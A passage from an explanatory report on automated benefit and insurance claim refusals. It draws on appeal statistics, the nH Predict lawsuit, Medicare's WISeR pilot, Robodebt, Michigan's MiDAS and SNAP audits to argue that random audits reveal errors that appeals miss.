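| Marketplace, HealthCare.gov insurers | In-network claims after treatment | 2024 | 19% | 0.3% | 34% |
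| Marketplace, eight largest | Prior authorization, non-urgent | 2025 | 18% | not published | 43% |
| Traditional Medicare | Prior authorization | 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% |

All these figures cover every kind of refusal. Insurers don't report separately on refusals that software proposed, so nobody can tell from these figures how often people appeal automated decisions or how often they win.

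The 80.7% in Medicare Advantage concerns treatment that patients hadn't yet had, while the 34% in marketplace plans concerns bills for treatment they had, so the difference isn't good evidence that Medicare Advantage insurers make far worse decisions. For the same kind of request in 2025, the figures were 67% in Medicare Advantage and 43% in marketplace plans. The inspector general of the federal health department has suggested a reason for the remaining difference. When a Medicare Advantage plan rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, so the plan has a motive to look carefully before rejecting it. A marketplace insurer can expect no further challenge, since patients took only about 4% of their lost appeals to an outside reviewer.

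The fall from 80.7% to 67% in Medicare Advantage may not reflect a real change, because the 2025 figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers.

### Why the success rate is not the error rate

Four in five appeals succeed, but this doesn't show how many refusals were wrong, because patients and doctors appeal so few of them. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million requests at least in part. Patients and doctors didn't appeal 3.6 million of those refusals, and appeals reversed about 380,000. The share of refusals that could have been reversed on appeal is therefore between 9.3%, if none of the unappealed ones would have been, and 97.8%, if all of them would have been.

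The share of refused or reduced claims that were decided wrongly is probably much lower than the success rate of appeals suggests, because people with a strong case have more reason to appeal. Suppose an office refuses or reduces 1,200 claims a month and 200 of those decisions are wrong. Suppose also that 30% of the people with a wrong decision appeal, and 2% of the rest. The office gets 80 appeals and decides them all correctly, so 60 succeed. The success rate is 75%, but only about 17% of the 1,200 decisions were wrong. The other 140 people with wrong decisions never appealed.

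Two sets of outside reviews fit the self-selection explanation. In Medicare Advantage, where lost appeals go to an outside reviewer automatically, only 3% succeeded at that stage in data up to 2022, according to the Commonwealth Fund. In New York, where patients have to ask for an outside review, reviewers overturned 43.1% of the Anthem Blue Cross Blue Shield refusals that reached them, 51.1% of Aetna's and 85% of those by a smaller insurer, Centers Plan for Healthy Living, according to ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says*. The programs, treatments and reviewers all differ, so self-selection may explain only part of the gap.

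An appeal can also succeed because it includes new documents. If a doctor forgot to attach a scan, the insurer may have been right both to refuse the request and to approve it on appeal. KFF raises this possibility. The patient has still waited for care she needed, but her successful appeal isn't evidence that the software misjudged the file. An insurer may also pay because disputing the claim would cost more than paying it.

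Low success rates are no more informative. A company could reach one by deciding well or by rejecting good appeals.

### nH Predict: a lawsuit about who decided

Patients and the families of patients who had died filed the most prominent American lawsuit over automated refusals in November 2023, against UnitedHealth, one of the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, and its subsidiary naviHealth. The plaintiffs allege that the companies used a program called nH Predict, which projects how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, to cut off payment for nursing facilities while doctors still thought the patients needed them. The suit is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man with a broken leg and ankle. His family says they paid roughly $150,000 for his care after coverage stopped.

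Many people know the UnitedHealth suit for an alleged error rate of 90%. The figure was circulating again in September 2026, when Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, corrected posts that presented the old case as breaking news. According to the complaint, 90% is the share of appealed refusals that were later reversed, and only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. So even if the figure is right, it describes a tiny and probably unusual group.

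The patients have better evidence from a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The news outlet STAT also reported that managers set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. If so, employees had little room to disagree with the algorithm, whatever their job titles. But the rising refusal rate could also mean that UnitedHealth had been paying for stays that were too long.

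UnitedHealth says the suit has no merit and denies that it uses the tool to make coverage decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services arm, told Becker's that staff use the tool as a guide to what help a patient may need in the facility and at home, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

The court has narrowed the case to the second dispute, over who made the decisions. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the patients argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would decide. As with Cigna, the patients' claim rests on a promise the company made.

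UnitedHealth then tried to restrict the first round of evidence to the named patients, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused. Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what savings it expected from buying naviHealth, how its internal AI board reviewed the tool, and how it evaluated and disciplined the employees who recommended care. It does not have to hand over the source code, the data or the underlying medical guidelines. The documents could show whether doctors were free to depart from the projection, but they would be less useful for showing how often the projection was wrong.

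By August 2026, the patients and UnitedHealth were disputing damages. According to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), one measure of damages is the extra premium that members paid for a review process they allegedly didn't get. Under this measure, the court wouldn't have to decide whether each refusal was medically wrong. UnitedHealth wanted to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars customers from suing over a price that a regulator has accepted. The patients objected that the company had raised this defence far too late.

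Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after they sued. For someone who needs another two weeks in a nursing facility, a lawsuit can only provide money afterwards.

### WISeR: Medicare's own trial of AI review

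Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, used to require advance approval for very few treatments. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there now need advance approval for 13 services that officials consider prone to fraud or overuse, including spinal injections for back pain. Private companies assess the requests with the help of AI.

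A human clinician must review every refusal. One of the companies, Virtix Health, says on its *WISeR Model* page that a licensed physician reviews each one and that technology alone never declines a request.

The government has published no figures on how many WISeR refusals people appeal or how many appeals succeed. Some results on refusals are available:

- In Texas, about 62% of requests win approval on first submission and 84% after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.
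- Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix, which covers Washington, refused more than it approved, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing the government.
- In Ohio, the company Innovaccer told Medicare shortly before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was.

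In Texas, more than half of the requests that were not approved at first were approved later. This is the closest thing to a public figure on how often a person reverses an AI-assisted first review, but a doctor's office may have added records between the two decisions.

The 16% that still failed is about twice the refusal rate in Medicare Advantage, but lower than the 22.9% rate in traditional Medicare's older approval programs in 2024. Officials picked these services because they suspected waste, and spending on one of them, skin substitutes for wounds, had risen nearly 700% in two years. If they were right, the refusal rate should be high.

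In KFF Health News's *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, said he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but the reviewer refused the surgery because of numbness. An Arizona doctor requested an injection in a patient's neck and received a refusal about the mid-back. Doctors suspect that the AI is making things up. Jeremy Friese, whose company Humata Health handles the reviews in Oklahoma, said he hadn't heard of any such case. Outsiders can't tell whether the software or a hurried clinician made these mistakes, but either way the doctor has to send the file again or appeal. In another case, a wound-care team told the HMP Global Learning Network that they had spent months on appeals while treating the patient unpaid.

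Some patients couldn't appeal because they didn't know what had been decided. In February, Medicare's agency told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. It told Zyter, the Arizona company, that doctors and patients there hadn't received any letters, Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. At the University of Washington's hospitals, urgent approvals that had taken one day were taking 15 to 20 days, according to a report from Senator Cantwell's office. The companies mostly blamed a rushed start, and Zyter said its workflows had met the deadlines since the end of February.

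Under the payment rules of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a WISeR company earns money from a refusal only if nobody overturns it on resubmission or appeal. This safeguard depends on patients' willingness to appeal. In 2022, appeals reversed fewer than 2% of refusals in traditional Medicare's older programs. At that rate, appeals would cost a WISeR company its payment on about one refusal in fifty, although it would lose more to resubmissions. Poor quality scores reduce the payments by only 5% to 10%.

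Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, concedes that traditional Medicare encourages doctors to order too many services by paying them for each one, but she objects to advance approval as the remedy. She told KFF Health News that advance approval saves insurers money partly by imposing delays and inconvenience on patients. If WISeR saves money the same way, some of the savings will come from care that patients needed.

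The Medicare prior authorization pilot runs to the end of 2031 unless Congress stops it. In June 2026 a House committee voted to cut off its funding, but that bill stalled. In July the Senate defeated an attempt to end the pilot, on party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Congress's temporary spending law, which keeps the pilot going, expires on 11 December.

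### Robodebt: when recipients had to prove they owed nothing

Under the Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the Australian government made people disprove debts it had calculated wrongly. The scheme's software used simple arithmetic, not AI.

Australians on benefits reported their income every fortnight, and the tax office had a figure from their employers for the whole year. When the two didn't match, staff used to investigate, asking employers for pay records if necessary. Under Robodebt, the software instead sent the recipient a letter asking her to explain the difference. If she didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that were sometimes years old, the software divided the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from that.

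For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 between July and December, lose her job, and live on unemployment benefit from January to June. She truthfully reports no income for those six months. The software spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so it records A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when she had none. At roughly 2016 rates, a single adult received A$528 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned between A$104 and A$254 and 60 cents for each dollar above that.

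| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | nothing |
| What the software assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | nothing | A$528 |
| Benefit the software thought she was due | not relevant | about A$5 |

The software calculates that the government overpaid her by about A$523 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of roughly A$6,800, but she owes nothing. Averaging is accurate only when a person's pay is steady all year, which is seldom true of people who need benefits for part of a year.

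Every kind of burden that Herd and Moynihan describe had moved to recipients. They had to work out what averaging was, though the letters barely explained it. They had to collect old payslips from employers who might have closed, although the government had legal powers to collect them and recipients did not. They also had to live with an official accusation that they had taken money they weren't due. Some never saw the letter because it went to an old address, and learned about the debt from a debt collector or a missing tax refund.

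An appeals system can correct individual decisions for years while the faulty rule behind them stays in use. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals, ruled that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't challenge the ruling in a higher court, where a loss would have been public and binding. It accepted the result for the person who had appealed and kept sending debt letters to others.

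The government stopped relying on income averaging alone only after a test case. Deanna Amato sued with the help of Victoria Legal Aid after the government seized her tax refund over a claimed debt of more than A$2,700. When officials checked her actual pay, they found she owed A$1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that the debt was unlawful. By then it had wrongly claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

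A Royal Commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way would require a change in the law, but ministers approved it without one. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. He rejects that finding. Holmes also heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debts.

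The government refunded the money it had collected and dropped the remaining debts. In 2021 the court approved a settlement of A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs, which is less than A$300 for each person who had paid. After the Royal Commission uncovered evidence of what officials had known, the recipients reopened the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval, or about A$1,100 each if shared equally among the 433,000.

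Robodebt was an extreme case, since most software isn't wrong by design. But the agency did the damage by treating a missing reply as confirmation of its own guess, a small step that any claims office could easily take.

### Who gives up

The federal data can't show whether poorer, sicker or less educated people appeal less, because insurers report totals without any details about the patients. The evidence on who is left out is therefore mostly indirect.

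Claimants' knowledge of their appeal rights varies with their type of insurance. In KFF's survey, 58% of people on Medicare knew they could appeal to an outside body, compared with 45% on Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes, and 34% with marketplace plans. In the same survey, people in fair or poor health were more likely than others to have had problems with their insurance. The people with the most mistakes to correct are therefore often too unwell to pursue them easily. A man recovering from a stroke, for example, may need a relative or a nurse to file his appeal before a noon deadline.

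Income is linked to claim refusals even before an appeal. Hoagland, Yu and Horný (2024), in *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care*, found that patients with household incomes under $30,000 had 43% higher odds of having a preventive care claim refused than those with incomes over $100,000.

Some economists have defended burdens as a way of sorting people. Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that if claiming takes effort, people who need the money least won't bother. For appeals, this would mean that those who give up mostly had weak cases. Deshpande and Li tested the idea for disability benefits in *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), using the closure of local offices that helped people apply. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10% but the number of recipients fell by 16%, so the closures disproportionately kept out people who would have qualified.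 The effect was largest for those with little education and moderately severe conditions. The study covers applications rather than appeals, but appealing requires the same abilities, and usually more of them.

Patients also depend on their doctor's office, which often files the appeal. Hospitals in Washington told their association that they had hired staff to handle WISeR's paperwork. A small clinic may not be able to afford extra staff.

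### Do AI-written appeals help?

AI has made it much cheaper to write an appeal. Fight Health Insurance, a free website by the software engineer Holden Karau, drafts a letter from the refusal and the patient's details. Claimable charges about $40 and handles a limited list of treatments. It has advertised a success rate above 80%, but like other success rates, this is a poor guide to how refused patients in general would fare, because Claimable's customers noticed the refusal, thought it worth paying to fight, and needed a treatment on the list. Nobody seems to have run a trial that gave the tool to some refused patients and not to others.

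An ordinary chatbot may help most with learning costs. The homeowner could paste in the insurer's letter and find out in a minute that a burst pipe isn't normally a flood. Otherwise, she might never know there was a mistake. The chatbot can also find the deadline and organize her account. It can't help people who don't open the insurer's letter, and it can't get a report from the plumber. If it fills that gap with an invented detail or a policy clause that doesn't exist, the insurer has a reason to distrust the rest of her reply.

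As AI makes appeal letters easier to write, the office will also receive more weak appeals. Suppose that in the invented office the share of wrongly refused claimants who appeal doubles to 60%, while the share among the rightly refused rises from 2% to 20%. The office now gets 320 appeals a month instead of 80. It corrects 120 mistakes instead of 60, but the success rate drops from 75% to 37.5%. A manager who saw only the success rate might conclude that AI was just producing meritless appeals, and overlook the 60 additional people a month who got what the office owed them.

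The extra 240 appeals would take 160 hours at 40 minutes each, slightly more than one full-time post, and cost about $5,900. The 60 extra corrections would be worth $12,000, which more than covers that cost. But as with the threshold for review, the added appeals would not be worth their cost to an office that counts only its own $50 share of each mistake.

If the office doesn't hire anyone, everybody waits longer, including people who wrote their appeals by hand. The office may also use software to answer the appeals. KFF expects both sides to use AI and notes that oversight may be difficult. A model that processes the appeal but still takes "flood" from the original file could produce a well-written letter rejecting the homeowner's argument.

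The office could avoid many of these letters by listing in the notice the facts it relied on, such as "cause of loss: flood", with a simple way to dispute each one. The homeowner would see the error at once and could send the plumber's report. An employee would need a few minutes to check the report, instead of 40 for a polished three-page appeal.

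## Finding errors by audit rather than by complaint

A claims office can learn about its mistakes from claimants' appeals or look for them itself through audits. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) called these approaches "fire alarms" and "police patrols" when describing how the US Congress oversees government agencies. In a police patrol, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work to look for trouble. With fire alarms, it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups report trouble. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress has good reason to prefer fire alarms, because other people do most of the watching.

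Claims offices rely on claimants to notice errors. An appeal might take a claimant 15 hours and the office 40 minutes. In an audit, the office does nearly all the work, although an auditor may still have to ask a claimant for documents. Audits and appeals also find different mistakes.

| Mistake | Does a complaint reveal it? | Does a random audit reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong denial that the claimant recognises | Yes, if she has the time and energy | Yes, if the file is in the sample |
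| A wrong denial that she accepts | No | Yes, if the file is in the sample |
| An overpayment | Hardly ever | Yes, if the file is in the sample |
| A faulty rule that affects thousands of people | Only if someone connects the complaints | Yes, as a pattern |
| A mistake in one claim out of 10,000 | Yes, if that claimant complains | Probably not |
| A false fact repeated in every document on file | Yes, because the claimant knows better | Only if the auditor contacts her |

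### Fourteen visible mistakes

Suppose 200 of the invented office's 314 remaining mistakes go against claimants and 114 go in their favor. If claimants appeal 10% of the 200, which is close to the appeal rate in Medicare Advantage, the office receives 20 justified appeals. If 70% of those succeed, managers see 14 mistakes. They don't see the 180 wrong denials that nobody appealed, the 6 that the office wrongly upheld, or the 114 overpayments.

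A manager who divided 14 by the month's 10,000 claims would put the error rate at 0.14%, when it is 3.14%. The count can also change when accuracy doesn't. If chatbots double the appeal rate, managers will see 28 mistakes and may blame a harmless software update. But they will still see 14 if the system starts overpaying twice as many people.

### How many files an audit needs

To estimate an error rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs a random sample of about

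n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m².

About 2% of the office's straight-through claims are wrong. To measure that rate to within one percentage point, the office needs to check about 750 files, or 63 a month for a year. The sample size hardly depends on how many claims the office handles, so an insurer with ten million claims could also check about 750.

Smaller samples can be falsely reassuring. Suppose an auditor checks 300 files and finds no mistakes. If 1% of all claims were decided wrongly, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be about 5% (0.99^300). The true error rate could therefore still be near 1%, or 80 wrong decisions a month among the straight-through claims.

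Checking 63 files at 40 minutes each takes 42 hours a month and costs about $18,600 a year. The auditor would find roughly 15 mistakes a year, worth $200 each or $3,000 in total, so the audit is a waste of money as a way of correcting individual claims.

The audit pays for itself if it reveals a pattern. Suppose again that 120 of the 160 monthly errors among straight-through claims come from 400 claims with photographed invoices. About 38 of the year's audited files would have photographed invoices, and about 11 of those would be wrong, compared with 4 of the other 718. An auditor would almost certainly notice the difference. If the office then sent all claims with photographed invoices to reviewers, it would spend $1,600 a month and prevent $14,400 of losses. The net saving would cover the cost of the audit in about six weeks, or in about nine months if the office counted only its own $50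 share of each mistake.

### MiDAS: 22 months of automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency ended up using both methods on the same set of decisions. In October 2013 it switched on MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. The software looked for mismatches between what unemployed people had told the agency and what their employers reported, and then decided whether each mismatch was fraud. It used fixed rules and was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The court describes these steps:

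1. MiDAS found a mismatch and sent the claimant a questionnaire. She had 10 days to answer online or 14 days by post.
2. If she didn't answer in time, the rules treated her silence as proof of deliberate fraud. If she did answer, some multiple-choice options led to the same finding even if she had also said that she hadn't meant to mislead anyone. The software had no way of judging intent.
3. MiDAS sent notices demanding the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. She had 30 days to appeal.
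4. If she didn't appeal or pay, the agency took her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to have an examiner review the software's proposed decisions and to warn claimants that silence would count against them. The agency's new questionnaire left out that warning. Some of CSG's advice was less cautious, since it also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

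Kruth (2015), in *New unemployment system flags more fraud, but advocates say many are innocent*, describes two men whom judges later cleared. George Patterson, a millwright, had recorded every benefit payment and confirmation number in a ledger, but he still had to spend $2,000 on a lawyer to fight a demand for $18,000. After he won, the agency accused him again over the same period of unemployment. David Vela, an electrician, learned of his case when he began losing a quarter of his pay each week. The agency had sent its decision to the wrong address two years earlier.

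Each judge saw only one claimant at a time, so somebody had to connect the cases. In 2014 Steve Gray's law clinic for unemployed workers noticed that far more clients were arriving with fraud accusations, and it learned through their appeals that a computer was making the findings. Gray and Luke Shaefer, a professor of social work, checked the clinic's impression against public statistics and sent a memo to the federal Labor Department in May 2015. *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* (Gerdes, 2016) reprints the memo. Michigan's unemployment agency had recorded 26,882 fraud cases in four quarters, although new claims were at a forty-year low. The share of overpayments it attributed to fraud had risen from about a tenth to more than a third.

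The memo also explains why so few people appealed. Many had stopped claiming long before and moved house. One woman received 20 separate notices about the same issue and had to protest each one. People accused of fraud also lost access to the state's free representation at hearings, which made the accusation harder to answer.

The memo led to federal and state reviews, according to Bridge Michigan's *Reformer hired to fix Michigan's unemployment system quits as problems mount* (2020). A union and a legal centre had also sued that April. In August 2015, after 22 months, the agency stopped letting the software make fraud findings. The state's auditor general then reported that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them, and that the queue for hearings had peaked at more than 26,000 cases, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*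 (2016).

### What the re-examination found

The agency first reviewed 22,427 of the computer's findings and concluded that 20,965, or 93%, weren't fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The agency then agreed to re-examine the rest as part of a settlement in the federal lawsuit.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the complete results. Appeals had resolved 4,955 cases, and nobody had appealed the other 62,784. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of the unappealed cases, and the agency reversed 85% of those fraud findings. Staff had been involved in the remaining 22,589, and the agency reversed 44% of them.

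That makes about 44,000 wrong findings among people who had never appealed. Even if all 4,955 appeals had succeeded, they would have corrected only about a tenth of all the wrong findings. But the 62,784 cases were re-examined only because a few thousand people appealed and a law clinic noticed.

Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies the widely cited 93% error rate to more than 60,000 findings, but that rate comes from the first batch alone. The completed review implies a rate of about 70% for the cases that nobody appealed. An error here means that the agency couldn't support an accusation of fraud. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to cheat. They might still have owed the overpayment, but they didn't owe the penalty of up to four times that amount.

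An inexpensive audit in the first months could have exposed the problem. If 70% of findings were wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain about 70 errors, give or take 9. But the result would have depended on what the auditor counted as an error. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter, much as Robodebt averaged income over a year. The federal Labor Department ruled out averaging wages this way only later. An auditor in 2013 who accepted averaging as valid would have approved many of these findings.

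### Ten years to repayment

In August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. Eighteen months later, according to *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (Michigan Governor's Office, 2019), it still couldn't reach about 500 of the people it owed. Letters were again part of the problem. Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs in the *Cahoo* case, had lost almost $6,000 in wages and tax refunds after notices went to an address she had left. When the agency reconsidered her case in 2016, its letter came back undeliverable.

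A separate lawsuit sought compensation as well as refunds. Legal News reports that in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited it to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015, which excluded many of the system's earlier victims. In October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,200 people were to share the money, Bridge Michigan (2024) reports, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. The payments were due in the first quarter of 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS made its first findings.

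Kohl, who has represented claimants, writes that the agency treats a finding as final if the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, even if the letter never arrived, and that it was still taking wages from some of these claimants.

### The monthly sample in food assistance

States check for errors in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income Americans buy food, without waiting for complaints. Every month, each state draws a random sample of households that receive benefits. State auditors re-examine the files, interview the participants again and collect new information about their circumstances. This lets them find a false fact that everyone in the office had copied, which rereading the file alone would not reveal.

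The auditors then compare each payment with the correct amount. In the 2024 fiscal year, a difference of more than $56 counted as an error. The state's payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments as a percentage of all benefits, so a state can't use overpayments to hide underpayments.

The payment error rate doesn't cover people whom the state wrongly refused, because the sample contains only households that receive benefits. States check refusals separately. This gap matters more now that Congress has tied states' costs to the rate. From October 2027, a state with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay at least 5% of its benefit costs, which the federal government used to cover in full. Some states could owe hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A state could avoid some payment errors by refusing doubtful applicants. State employees do the auditing, so they will also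 have a motive to overlook errors.

### Could AI lower the error rate?

In November 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* used these audit records to simulate reviews that catch errors before a state pays. The records show which real cases contained errors, so the simulation could estimate how many of those errors each kind of review would have corrected.

In the simulation, a statistical model can rank cases by risk, after which a reviewer searches one or more parts of each case, such as earned income. An AI system can also read the documents and flag specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the pay stub. A combined approach checks the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then searches cases without flags. The main assumptions favor the flags:

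| | Searching part of a case | Checking an AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's time | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance of correcting a real error | 50% | 80% |
| Chance that there is an error to find | Depends on the case | 80% |

At these rates, a reviewer who checks flags spends just under 8 minutes per error corrected (5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.8)). If one in five of the parts searched contained an error, ordinary searching would take 100 minutes per error corrected. Reviewers cost $40 an hour, of which the state pays $30 and the federal government pays $10.

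Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, the combined approach brought 26 below it, risk ranking alone 25, and AI flags alone 19. Flags alone did less well because the AI can't detect income that an applicant never mentioned. They worked well in California, where risk ranking needed about ten times as much staff time to reach the target, but they never brought Massachusetts below 6%. Where both risk ranking and the combined approach succeeded, risk ranking typically took about seven times as much staff time.

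The combined approach stayed cheaper in most places under every alternative assumption, but its advantage varied a lot. Risk ranking cost only 2.8 times as much if ordinary searches corrected 80% of errors instead of 50%, and it cost 4.2 times as much if checking a flag took 10 minutes instead of 5.

No AI system read case files for this study, so the study can't show that the flags would be 80% accurate. The cost estimates leave out building the system and the time needed to fix each error. The simulation also picks, in hindsight, the most successful set of parts to search, which makes risk ranking and the combined approach look better than a real agency could expect. It doesn't measure whether false flags would lead to extra paperwork that delays or discourages people who qualify. Still, the review costs were generally so far below the penalties that a state could underestimate them substantially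 and still save money. A small trial on real files would be worth paying for.

### The inspector general's sample of Medicare refusals

SNAP's payment error rate leaves out refusals, but the inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG) has audited refusals in another program, Medicare Advantage. Its staff randomly sampled 250 refusals of prior authorization and 250 refusals of payment that the program's 15 largest insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. According to a legal commentary by Pandya, they could use 247 of the prior authorization refusals and 183 of the payment refusals. Coding experts read every file, and doctors examined the medical records in some.

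Thirteen percent of the refused prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules, according to HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*. Advisory Board (2022) reports that the share was 18% for refused payment requests, and that insurers had reversed only about 3% of the prior authorization refusals.

This audit estimates the share of refusals that were wrong more precisely than appeals can. Appeals in Medicare Advantage succeeded 80.7% of the time in 2024, but the share of all refusals that were wrong could still have been anywhere between 9% and 98%. The audit's estimate is 13%, with a margin of about four points if the sample is treated as a simple random one. The two figures come from different years and reflect different standards, because an appeal can succeed on new evidence. Still, the gap between 13% and 80.7%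 supports the suspicion that people mostly appeal when they have a strong case.

Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* reports that the 13% rate projects to 1,631 wrong refusals in that week, or nearly 85,000 in a year at the same pace. The estimate rests on roughly 32 files, which shows how much a small random sample can reveal.

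The auditors could also look for the causes of errors. The HHS OIG report recommends that the agency that runs Medicare clarify when insurers may apply their own clinical criteria, and that insurers look for weaknesses that lead to mistakes by staff or software. The agency agreed. An insurer that simply paid each successful appeal would not need to find out what went wrong.

The inspector general has since published two more critical reports. Henry writes in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* that refusals were overturned 95% of the time in some cases. That figure presumably covers only challenged refusals, so it can't replace the 13%.

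### Why organisations audit so little

The regulators' survey found that some health insurers don't audit their AI models. Cost is one reason, but $18,600 a year is small for an office that handles 120,000 claims.

Managers may worry more about what an audit would find. If it finds that 15 of 756 straight-through files are wrong, the office has written evidence that about 1,900 of the year's 96,000 straight-through decisions are probably wrong. It then has to search for the rest or explain later why it didn't. Claimants' lawyers can ask for the audit, as the patients suing UnitedHealth have asked for its internal evaluations, so a manager may prefer not to have one to hand over.

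Leaving mistakes uncorrected can also be profitable. Suppose each of the invented office's mistakes is a $200 error. After 14 successful appeals, 186 wrong denials remain, which save the office $37,200 a month. The 114 overpayments cost it $22,800, so the office is $14,400 a month better off than if it had decided every claim correctly. It would gain even more by auditing only the claims it paid, since it could recover some of the overpayments and still keep the savings from wrong denials.

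According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), Michigan's fund for penalties and interest from fraud findings grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. Gray and Shaefer noted that a 2011 law let the agency keep part of what it collected. This doesn't show that anyone wanted false findings, but those whose budgets depended on the money had little reason to ask whether the findings were right.

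The governor and the agency's director had both left by the time the state agreed to the $20 million settlement, so the cost fell largely to their successors. *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023) reports that in June 2023 a divided federal appeals court sharply criticised the system but ruled that the agency's leaders didn't have to face a jury. Officials who expect that outcome have little personal reason to pay for an audit. An outside body that can demand one, as in SNAP and Medicare, takes that choice away from them.

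### What speaks for complaints

Claimants know things that no auditor can find in the file, for example that a loss recorded as a flood was really a burst pipe. In the Michigan agency's review of 6,872 reversed cases, 15% were reversed because staff reached the claimant and learned something new.

Complaints are also better than audits at finding rare mistakes. Suppose a fault affects one claim in 10,000, or one a month in the invented office. An audit of 756 of the year's 120,000 claims has about a 7% chance of including any of the twelve affected claims, while any of those claimants could report the fault the same day. Even a fault this rare could do serious harm if it made someone lose a house or miss an operation.

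People who deal with many claimants can be particularly useful, as Gray's clinic was. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) asked eight people, including municipal ombudsmen, campaigners and city staff, to map how a Dutch city used software to help decide welfare claims. They identified hazards that the city's public register of algorithms didn't show, such as claimants being unable to contest a wrong decision. The exercise was small and didn't measure how often such problems occurred.

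When an appeal succeeds, an employee can look for similar errors by searching for other claims with the same feature and outcome. For example, a plumber's report from one homeowner might lead the office to every burst pipe that the software had filed as a flood that month. The office would still need a random sample to find overpayments and the denials that nobody questioned.

### Were people any better?

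Human decisions were often wrong too, so an error rate of 3% would be an improvement if clerks used to get 5% wrong.

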